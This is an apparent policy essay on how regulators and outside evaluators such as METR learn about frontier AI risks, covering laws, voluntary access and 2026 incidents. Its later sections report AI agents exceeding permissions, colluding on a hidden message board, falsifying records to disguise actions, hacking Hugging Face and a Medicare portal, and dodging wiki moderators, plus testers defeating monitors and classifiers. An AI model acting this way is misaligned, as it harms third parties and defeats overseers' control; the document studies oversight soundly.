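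Even if the Act applies, the Commission receives the detailed report on a model's abilities only when the model goes on the market. For a model used only inside the company, it mainly receives a general description of the company's safety procedures, plus a report if something goes seriously wrong, so officials may not learn what the model can do.

Internal models also change quickly. A company that sells a model has to keep it fairly stable for its customers, but it can retrain an internal one whenever it likes. A model that the company assessed in January might train on the company's own code every day in February and gain access to new tools. By March it could be far more capable, even though no single change seemed important enough to report. All three laws let the company decide which changes are important. A company that retrained its model weekly would use about 13 versions between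 quarterly summaries.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill, would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. But the department would first have to know which company to ask, which is the circular problem described earlier. The bill's ban on deploying a model without complying applies only when the model leaves the developer's custody. A company could break the bill's other rules for years with an internal model, and officials might never know unless an insider told them.

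This problem is less severe for the best-known companies. Regulators already know that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train very large models, because all three sell them. An authority that can demand documents could start by asking each company for a list of every model above the threshold, released or not. A company that left one out would be lying to a regulator, which is riskier than writing a vague summary.

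More specific questions would also help. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, point out that neither SB 53 nor the EU code specifies what companies should disclose about their internal models. Their suggestions include:

- how long the models usually work without a human steering them
- what share of the changes to the company's training systems a human expert reviews
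- whether the company has tested if a model can consistently fool the systems that monitor it
- how the models score on a few public tests, updated at least every 90 days.

Under one proposal, companies would publish general answers and give the sensitive details to regulators or other trusted parties in confidence. If every company answered the same questions, an official could see, for example, that one lets its models work alone for days while another stops them after an hour. Comparing four summaries in four different formats would be much harder. Even with common questions, officials would still be relying on the companies' descriptions of themselves.

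Lawmakers could also change what triggers a duty. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* considers rules that would apply once a model does important work for the company or has access to sensitive systems, whether or not the company calls this research. Such rules would target the right models, but officials would depend on the company to tell them what each model does. A threshold based on the total computing power a company uses to run a model would be easier to check, but it could cover harmless models and miss dangerous ones.

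The thresholds in current laws have a similar weakness. They are based on the number of calculations used in training, but Charnock and colleagues note that a model can become far more capable if it uses more computing power while it works on a task. Revenue thresholds would also let a company that spends billions of dollars on an internal model and sells nothing escape the main duties in California and New York.

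### Voluntary access for government institutes

Governments also learn about models through cooperation with companies. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, works with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes this work as voluntary. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also depends on companies' consent.

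The institutes can see things the public cannot. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI gave both institutes access to unreleased versions of their classifiers, programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs. The government testers found ways around the classifiers, and the companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards. Companies have good reason to accept this help, because they want the flaws fixed before criminals find them.

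A company has less reason to volunteer evidence that it broke a promise or that a profitable model is too dangerous to sell. The institutes can therefore learn more easily about a model's abilities than about a company's conduct. A company can also end the arrangement, which gives officials a reason to avoid offending it.

### The White House accord

The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the White House accord with President Trump in September 2026. The accord focuses on voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Trump has encouraged "self-policing" by the industry.

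The planned board committees and outside auditors could still uncover a lot, since they may see files that no regulator has asked for. But the accord itself gives officials no power to fine a company that breaks its promises, and it gives no one else outside the company the power to force a remedy.

### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, does not need a new AI law to demand documents and testimony. In September 2026 one of its officials confirmed an investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, though an investigation is not evidence that any of them broke the law.

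The FTC's authority covers unfair and deceptive business practices, so it is most useful for policing company conduct. If a company told customers that it had tested a model for eight weeks and its records showed two, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive. Falsely claiming to have kept a promise under the voluntary accord might also count as deception. The FTC's powers do not depend on how much computation went into training a model. But it would struggle to build a case over a dangerous internal model if the company had told consumers nothing about it.

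In July 2026 the FTC also asked for comments on a proposed policy statement that federal law can override conflicting state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to do this. The FTC, which is now investigating AI companies, could therefore weaken the state laws that require those companies to report.

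### What Congress may add

No federal law yet gives an American regulator special powers over frontier AI companies. The most detailed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out duties that grow with the size of the company:

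- Every company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would publish a report when it releases a new model. It would also report critical safety incidents to a new under secretary in the Commerce Department. These would include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if that made a catastrophe materially more likely.
- A company with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also register, publish a safety framework, undergo a yearly audit and report catastrophic risks from its internal models.
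- A company with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to retain an independent verification organisation, an outside body that the department licenses to assess the company's safety measures continuously. This body could see unredacted records at any time.

If the verification organisation decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the secretary of commerce. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, though the secretary could renew a final order after making a new finding. The company could ask for a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order. Breaking an order could cost the company up to $10 million per violation per day.

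The bill would fill several of the gaps in existing law, especially for internal models. But each very large company would hire its own verification organisation, much as the polluting factories in Gujarat hired their own auditors. The department would license these organisations and Congress's audit office would report every year on their independence, which would partly offset the problem of companies hiring their own verifiers.

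The spending thresholds also leave a gap. A company that had spent $8 billion on an internal model but had no revenue would have only the duties of the lowest tier. The secretary could still order it to stop, but there would be no auditor or verification organisation to report a problem.

The bill has not become law. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would expand incident reporting and require audits and disclosures about AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement.

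Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, have been negotiating a separate bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that they wanted to give AI companies a legal duty to take reasonable care and the government the power to block unsafe models. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) adds that they were considering letting the secretary of commerce request proof that companies were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Officials could then rely partly on companies to document their precautions, instead of having to find evidence of danger themselves.

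Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks were at a standstill by the end of September. In November, Cruz said he hoped the parties would find common ground in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. The Associated Press reported on 4 December that lawmakers still had no clear consensus on the core of a bill.

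Employees' warnings have so far added to the demand for inspectors. In November, Axios reported that employees at OpenAI and Anthropic increasingly feared that their most powerful models could not be safely released. *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) quotes Senator Mark Kelly's response that "independent examiners in these companies" were needed immediately.

### Whether federal law should replace state law

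Congress also has to decide how far a federal law should override state laws (pre-emption). The FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers for independent audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. Trahan's office names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. State attorneys general could still choose to receive the federal reports and help enforce the federal rules.

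Trahan's newer outline would let states keep any law that protects people more than the federal one does. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted in late November that she had not released the full text. Somebody would still have to judge which law is more protective if, say, New York had a shorter deadline for reporting incidents but the federal law required more detail.

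*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) summarizes a debate held in December. Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, argued for a consistent national standard because conflicting state rules are expensive, especially for small businesses. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected to a proposed three-year bar on state laws, calling three years "a lifetime in AI."

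Schruers's argument about small businesses is weaker for frontier laws, whose main duties fall on a few very large companies. A national regulator would be better placed to compare companies than several state offices that each receive their own reports. But if Congress overrode the state laws and a later government underfunded the federal regulator, there might be nobody reading the reports. Keeping the state laws would reduce that risk somewhat, but it wouldn't give governments independent information about a company, since every office would be reading what the company wrote.

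### Which problems each power can reveal

| Power | Problems it can reveal | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety frameworks | Broken public commitments | Commitments too vague to break |
| Incident reports | Security breaches and accidents, including some with internal models | Anything the company has not noticed or does not admit |
| Quarterly summaries | Risky internal deployment | Details that the company leaves out |
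| Yearly audits | Broken commitments and weak security | Events between audits and decisions that nobody recorded |
| Demands for documents | Misleading reports and hidden test results | Files that officials do not know to ask for |
| Government tests of a model | Dangerous abilities, including some that nobody had noticed | Models that behave differently in tests, or that officials do not know exist |
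| Reports from several companies | Patterns across the industry | Problems that no company reports |

Unlike an evaluator or an employee, a government can compel a company to hand over documents and punish it for lying, as the US government punished the owner of Davis-Besse.

Governments can also require every company to report, including those that would never volunteer. An AI regulator that receives reports of the same strange behaviour from three companies could then warn a fourth to look for it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission did something similar when it asked for inspections at Davis-Besse after cracks were found at another nuclear plant. California and New York let their officials pass reports to other agencies, which could help them notice when several companies report the same problem.

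Only a government can legally order an unwilling company to stop. The EU has this power now, but its AI Act refers to restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model from the market. It is unclear whether the Commission could use that power to stop an American company from running a model on its own servers. The FRONTIER Act would explicitly cover internal use. But a regulator may know about a danger and still hesitate to act, as happened with the 737 MAX.

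Delay weakens all these powers. New York's law has not taken effect, and Illinois's audits have not begun. The FRONTIER Act would give the new under secretary 180 days after enactment to write several of the main rules. Even when rules apply, a company in California can take 15 days to report most incidents, and that period begins only when the company discovers the incident. An AI agent that breaks into another company's network could do its damage within hours, long before a report is due.

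Finally, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* warns that closer oversight would need regulators or auditors with enough technical expertise to interpret what they see. The inspectors at Davis-Besse lacked that expertise. An official who reads that a model "occasionally exceeded its permissions" would have to know whether that is a harmless bug or an early sign that the company is losing control of the model.

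People with that knowledge are scarce, and AI companies can pay them far more than governments normally do. A June 2026 draft of the federal legislation would have given CAISI about $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast. If each expert cost $500,000 a year, the whole budget would pay for 200 of them, with nothing left for the computers they need to test models.

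## What outside evaluators have been shown and what they found

Some people who can interpret an AI company's safety evidence work for outside evaluators. These organisations usually see only what a company agrees to show them, although the European Commission can now appoint independent experts to test a model without the company's consent. Over the past year, several companies have shown evaluators much more than before, including unreleased models, internal code and the records of a serious incident.

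### Testing a model and auditing a company

In a typical model test, evaluators give a model a set of tasks and score the results. The scores show what the model did under those conditions, but not who can copy its files, how staff use it or whether a manager ignored a warning before releasing the model.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes auditing the company as well as the model. The paper traces risk to how software, computing hardware and the company's decisions interact, and warns against judging the whole from one part. For instance, a released model might refuse every dangerous request in a test while engineers let a less restricted version run unsupervised on the company's servers.

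Auditors would cover deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. To do this, they might need training records, minutes of safety decisions and interviews with staff.

The paper also sets out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves:

- **AAL-1** matches the best practice of early 2026. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly draw conclusions about a particular system.
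- **AAL-2** gives auditors more non-public information, so that they depend less on the company's statements and can assess risks across the company. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- **AAL-3 and AAL-4** would leave auditors with fewer assumptions to take on trust. At AAL-4 they could rule out any deception by the company that was serious enough to matter. Neither level is feasible yet.

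An evaluator at AAL-1 could accept a company's false assurance, as California's regulator accepted Audi's. Three of the paper's many authors are from METR, which has an interest in more outside assessment, but their involvement makes the paper's low rating of current practice more believable.

### Hands-on tests by governments

Some problems appear only when an expert tries to make a system fail. In July 2025 CAISI, the US government's testing office, examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two new security flaws the testers found. The testers first thought OpenAI's other defences made the flaws useless to an attacker, but they later built an attack that succeeded about half the time and could have let a skilled attacker control the computer systems the agent was using.

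The testers had to persist after their first result looked reassuring. OpenAI chose to publicise this example, so it is weak evidence of how often government tests find something serious or what happens when a finding embarrasses the company.

A government that needs a company's consent to test a model may not get to test it. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Some people in Britain feared that only the US government would get to review the most advanced models.

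### Checking a company's own argument

Anthropic publishes reports that make its case about how much risk its models pose, and METR has reviewed parts of several of them. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received drafts from Anthropic both with and without redactions, so it could read text that was withheld from the public.

METR then reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 report that covers the danger of models automating research and development. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists the non-public evidence METR used: five passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion, though the models could still have been as safe as Anthropic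 thought. METR (2026) also expected Anthropic to make particular revisions to the public report. An evaluator with no legal powers can therefore get a willing company to correct a document.

Anthropic's next report, in August, ran to 186 pages and covered February to July. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes the changes. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It kept the risk from automated research at "low" but was less sure of this, because its models now scored too high on its best tests for the results to be very informative. Anthropic also disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had failed to notice for eleven months. The commentator Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Anthropic also disclosed an instance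 in which unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring.

A reviewer can spot weak reasoning and missing evidence by reading a company's argument. The classifier gap is harder to catch this way, because Anthropic could not report a gap it had not noticed.

These reviews also take time. METR's *Updates* page dates its review of the August report's misalignment section to 20 October and its review of the automated research section to 5 November, twelve weeks after Anthropic published the report. By then METR had evaluated a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and recommends that auditors state the conditions under which each finding stops being valid.

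### Inside four companies

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their best internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report*. They also let METR read the models' raw "chains of thought", the reasoning a model writes out before it acts or answers. They provided non-public information about how staff used AI, how the companies monitored it and how fast it was improving.

METR wanted to know whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. It organised the evidence as a detective might:

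- Means: what harmful actions could the agents take?
- Motive: might they attempt such actions?
- Opportunity: could they succeed despite the company's safeguards?

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that could survive serious efforts to stop it. It expected such deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months.

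None of the four companies could approve or block the final report, an improvement on earlier arrangements in which METR had to submit some reports for approval. But each company could redact its own information, and METR told readers about redactions only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, so some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither easy to defend nor very relevant, and avoided inviting comparisons between the companies.

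The companies could also leave the project unannounced at any point before they approved the use of their information. Such departures can bias a study even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose ten companies join a similar project and evaluators find serious weaknesses at three. If two of those three leave, the published report covers eight companies, one of which has a serious weakness. Readers would see a rate of 12.5 per cent instead of 30 per cent and have no way to know that two companies had left.

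METR could describe a risk across the industry, but a regulator would struggle to tell from the public report which company to inspect first.

### Weaknesses that the companies had missed

AI companies use monitoring systems to catch their own agents misbehaving. In early 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic looking for weaknesses in some of these systems, in a project that an Anthropic employee had started. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) states that the researcher, playing the role of a misbehaving model, could defeat existing monitors with modest effort. METR added that this would be very hard for the models of the time because their written reasoning would have given them away.

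METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, ran a similar pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. Each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the pilot found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored.

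METR also estimated that only 75 to 94 per cent of internal agent traffic from OpenAI's more powerful models was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. The other 6 to 25 per cent was outside the system. An engineer might know that her own team's agents were not covered without knowing the total.

In both exercises, outsiders took only weeks to find new faults in systems that engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI had built and worked with daily. This suggests that people inside a company don't already know all its weaknesses, so giving them the freedom to report would not be enough to expose them all. Outsiders may be better at finding faults because their only task is to break the system, while the staff also have to keep it running.

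OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. In some earlier evaluations, METR and Redwood could disclose that a company had redacted something, but this time they had no right to do so on their own. Readers can't judge how serious the security flaws were, though there is good reason to keep the details private. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws that affected its live safeguards, but the evaluators did not check.

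### The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR researchers and Redwood's chief scientist then spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is the most detailed outside account of a serious AI incident so far.

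OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but the investigators found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, and many recognised that the attack was outside their task. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained small entries that agents had falsified while experimenting with ways to disguise their actions.

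The investigators learned much of this because they kept asking for data. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and at first supplied about 285 transcripts, which its staff had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. That method could easily miss agents that read the message board but did not join the attack. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice. On the last visit, it gave them 1,196 transcripts, including some they already had. These were chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. Wijk and colleagues report that both extra visits led them to significantly expand and revise their findings.

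The evaluators also checked whether OpenAI had left out anything important. They picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked in the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. If many transcripts had been missing, many messages would have had no matching agent. The agents in the transcripts accounted for well over 95 per cent of the board's activity, although parts of many transcripts were missing. OpenAI had supplied both the messages and the transcripts, so the check was not fully independent, but hiding an agent would have meant removing its traces from both.

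But the investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and could not run the internal model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI said its own researchers could not use either. They could not read millions of words of transcripts in six days, so they relied on AI agents to analyse them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also the model behind about 5 per cent of the attackers. The investigators caught it making mistakes and could not rule out that it had misled them.

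OpenAI also set the boundaries of the inquiry. The agreement covered seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why, and excluded:

- whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern
- how it had arisen in training
- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked
- how far the security breach had spread
- whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were any good.

METR had called for a broader investigation before the inquiry started. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* summarises METR's proposal, under which outsiders would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's remedies would work. METR accepted that this could take weeks or months and that a narrower inquiry could establish the basic facts sooner.

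OpenAI's staff disagreed about how much to show outside evaluators. Mia Glaese, the company's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders away from its intellectual property, while the researcher Tomek Korbak worried that METR would see too little (The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*). OpenAI later dismissed Korbak and two other safety researchers over their handling of sensitive information, and the three dispute its reasons.

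### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later. But in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, two people quoted anonymously said that as recently as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking to approve the full text of reports.

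Anthropic's deal with METR, announced on 15 October, was more generous than those early demands. The company cannot veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents or practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, but METR may publicly dispute them without revealing the withheld information. Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues who work on safety, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

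Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access for outside evaluators. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. One of them is SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. Evaluators at the middle level get more information and can publish without permission, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. Only METR has the highest level, which is close to an employee's access.

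Even METR may not see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' internal designs. Companies guard these designs because a rival could copy them, but a design can also affect safety. METR's work on the four companies and on the Hugging Face attack depended on reading what models wrote as they reasoned. The Wall Street Journal reports that people at AI companies have discussed designs that would let models reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning. A METR researcher at Anthropic could notice that the written reasoning had become shorter but might not be able to find out why, whereas an engineer who worked on the design would know.

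Companies have some reason to fear leaks. In August METR disclosed two security incidents of its own. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, though METR believes they obtained no sensitive information. Companies have discussed having their staff watch embedded evaluators at work, and banning anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The ban would protect trade secrets but make it harder for one person to notice the same fault at two companies.

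Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replied in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get teams of examiners and that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company. He is right about the workload, since the six could spend most of their time reading the documents now open to them. METR also lacks the legal power over Anthropic that a bank examiner's agency has over the bank.

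### How much depends on goodwill

| Exercise | What the evaluators could see | Limits on what they could publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR's study of four companies, February–March 2026 | The best internal models, their raw reasoning, and information on use and monitoring | Each company could redact its own information or leave unannounced |
| Test of OpenAI's monitoring, July–August 2026 | Internal code, documents and some staff | Only a broad summary, with redactions the evaluators could not independently disclose |
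| Hugging Face inquiry, published August 2026 | About 1,300 transcripts, the message board and nine OpenAI researchers | OpenAI could redact any non-public information |
| METR's team at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Systems and tools similar to those of Anthropic's risk staff | Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute publicly |

Access has clearly grown since 2025, when METR was reviewing drafts of a single company's report. The rights to publish have improved less steadily.

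METR acknowledges that it needs good relationships with companies and that this influenced the design of its four-company study and decisions during it. METR and Redwood acknowledged a similar influence on the Hugging Face inquiry. They edited their report's emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, and Reuters reports that the risk of deterring companies from inviting evaluators after serious incidents affected what they wrote and redacted. They stood by their findings.

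Paying evaluators differently would not remove this pressure. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face inquiry, though it used free computing credits to analyse the data. By August 2026 it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. METR can manage without a fee, but it still depends on companies for access to unreleased models. Of the changes tried in Gujarat, random assignment would help most.

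The evaluators' defenders can point out that METR criticised Anthropic's reasoning, found holes in both companies' monitoring and described an attack that badly embarrassed OpenAI. That is a much better record than the Gujarati auditors had under the old system. The evaluators also disclose many of the limits on their work, which would otherwise be unknown.

But nobody can count the findings that companies kept out of the reports, and none of these three required a company to give up a profitable model.

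A commenter on a LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* suggested investigating serious AI incidents like transport accidents. Neutral investigators would have the same access and editorial independence as the National Transportation Safety Board, and the law would require this if companies did not agree to it. That would stop a company from limiting an inquiry to seven questions, but officials would still need to know that an incident had happened.

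The law would most affect what evaluators learn about company conduct. The Hugging Face investigators could study the agents' reasoning in detail, but the agreement kept them from judging the people who set up the test and its safeguards. METR's team at Anthropic has a wider scope because it may publish findings about the company's practices, but it would still depend on employees to learn about anything managers kept out of the records.

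## How the AI incidents of 2026 came to light

In 2026, AI agents that companies were training or testing repeatedly got into outside computer systems without permission. The sample is small, but for several incidents it is now fairly clear who noticed first, who told the public and how long that took. No regulator is known to have found any of them first.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face detected the attack itself. Its security system uses an AI model to separate real warnings from everyday noise, and several warnings together pointed to a break-in. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, attributes the attack to an autonomous AI system but leaves open which model powered it. By then, the company had informed law enforcement. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests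 because they contained real attack code. They had to use an openly available model on their own computers instead.

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier. OpenAI gives these dates in its technical report on the incident:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and cases of agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a test of hacking ability in which agents were using a message board, but advised that there was no need to stop the test.
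- On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed an internal server. The next day staff discovered that someone or something had gained an administrator's control over it. They blocked the routes they knew of, and the hacking tests resumed on 7 July.
- From 11 to 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face.
- On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer that wanted to know whether its own data was safe.
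- On 19 July, another alert led staff to investigate strange activity on OpenAI's own systems.
- On 20 July, they found Hugging Face access keys among files the agents had stored, and contacted Hugging Face. It had already replaced two of the keys because of the break-in, which suggested that both companies were investigating the same attack.
- On 21 July, OpenAI told the public.

These dates broadly match the timeline in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, which the software developer Willison (2026) compiled from an OpenAI conference talk, though both rely on OpenAI's own account.

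The public heard of the attack five days after it began and learned who was responsible five days later. By then, eight weeks had passed since OpenAI's staff first saw agents behaving this way. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the technical report that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals could have triggered a faster response.

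OpenAI also states that in early July the leaders in charge of incident response did not understand that agents were communicating with one another, or why it mattered. Yet the staff who handled the alert on 27 June had already found the message board. There is no public evidence that anyone tried to warn those leaders and met resistance, or kept quiet out of fear. The people who had the information seem not to have passed it on because they did not think it important, much as happened with the rust in the filters at Davis-Besse. Whistleblower protection would not have helped with that, but an inspector who read the alerts and knew enough to be worried might have asked why the test was still running.

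OpenAI would probably have found out about the break-in at Hugging Face without Hugging Face's announcement, because its own monitoring raised the alert on 19 July that led staff to the access keys. Engadget's *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days*, relaying a Reuters report, also says that OpenAI's staff found the evidence in internal logs that weekend. But the alert went off because agents were by then attacking OpenAI's own systems. If they had stopped after breaking into Hugging Face, OpenAI might have noticed much later. Nobody can know whether OpenAI would have told the public about the attack if Hugging Face had kept it quiet.

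### The German wiki

In May, a different group of OpenAI's agents began posting on DseWiki, a mostly inactive German website about programming that anyone could edit. They had research questions to answer within a time limit, and they left answers on the site for one another. OpenAI had allowed them to read the web but not to post on it. They were able to post anyway because some old websites accept edits through the same kind of request that a browser uses to open a page.

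According to *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026), a moderator noticed the posts on 2 June and cleaned them up as spam. In mid-June the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. When the moderator deleted pages in alphabetical order, the agents created backup copies with names beginning "ZZZ". The activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a short burst in early July.

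The moderator was probably the first outsider to notice. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, but anyone can choose such a name, and a moderator who deletes spam has little reason to ask whether an AI company has lost control of an experiment.

After the Hugging Face attack, independent researchers known as the Nightingale collective set out to find other traces of AI agents on the internet. They asked an AI model which kinds of website an agent could write to if it could only send requests to read pages. The answers included early wikis, so the researchers searched those. They published their findings on 4 September, 103 days after the agents started posting on DseWiki. They also published the data so that others could check their work.

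Reuters reported the story on the same day, with details from unnamed sources that the researchers could not have found on a website. The sources said that OpenAI officials had known about the wiki for weeks and kept it quiet, and that some people at OpenAI, including legal advisers, had resisted attempts to widen the investigation. An OpenAI spokesperson denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. Nolan (2026) points out in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it and did not say when it had learned of it.

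OpenAI may have known about the agents in June, much earlier than "weeks ago". The researchers found that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after visits to the wiki from addresses linked to OpenAI, and inferred that employees had discovered the agents and shut them down. The timing fits that explanation, but the agents might also have stopped because their training run was due to end.

OpenAI said publicly that the incident was similar to others it had already disclosed, and argued that the industry has no standard for reporting such behaviour. This is a fair point, because agents in training behave oddly so often that nobody would read a public notice about each case. But these agents had posted thousands of messages on someone else's website over several weeks, and the owner might reasonably have expected an explanation.

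Willison doubts that OpenAI would have tried to cover up something so easy to find, since the evidence was on dozens of public websites. But the evidence had been there all summer and nobody had connected it to OpenAI, so a company could have hoped that nobody would make the connection.

The European Commission may have known about the wiki incident before the public did. Three days after the story broke, it confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, a spokesperson would not say when the report had arrived. If it arrived before 4 September, the duty to report had worked and officials had kept the information confidential; otherwise, OpenAI had told the Commission something it could already read in the news.

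Once people knew what to look for, they found more sites. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers found the first additional one within hours. Kenneth DeGraff, a software developer and former congressional aide, told Reuters, in a story carried by Euronext, that he had found agents' messages on at least ten more. He also told Fortune (2026) that agents had collected passcodes other people had accidentally left exposed online and used them to take data meant for the public from an FBI website on crime statistics.

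### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine got around the restrictions on an Australian government website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent reached both public and non-public files. OpenAI told CNBC that the agent had seen combined health statistics and internal file names, and that there was no sign it had opened patients' records, according to Reporter.gr's *Νέο καμπανάκι για την ΤΝ*.

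OpenAI discovered in mid-August that its agent had got into an Australian Medicare portal in June, when it reviewed earlier training and tests after the Hugging Face attack. It told the Australian government on 10 September. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws on the Guardian's reporting, describes the notice as a five-paragraph email to a public inbox. Staff at Services Australia, which runs the portal, checked that inbox once a day. They read the email on 11 September, informed the national cyber security agency on 15 September and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, had met Sam Altman earlier that month and said that Altman did not mention the incident.

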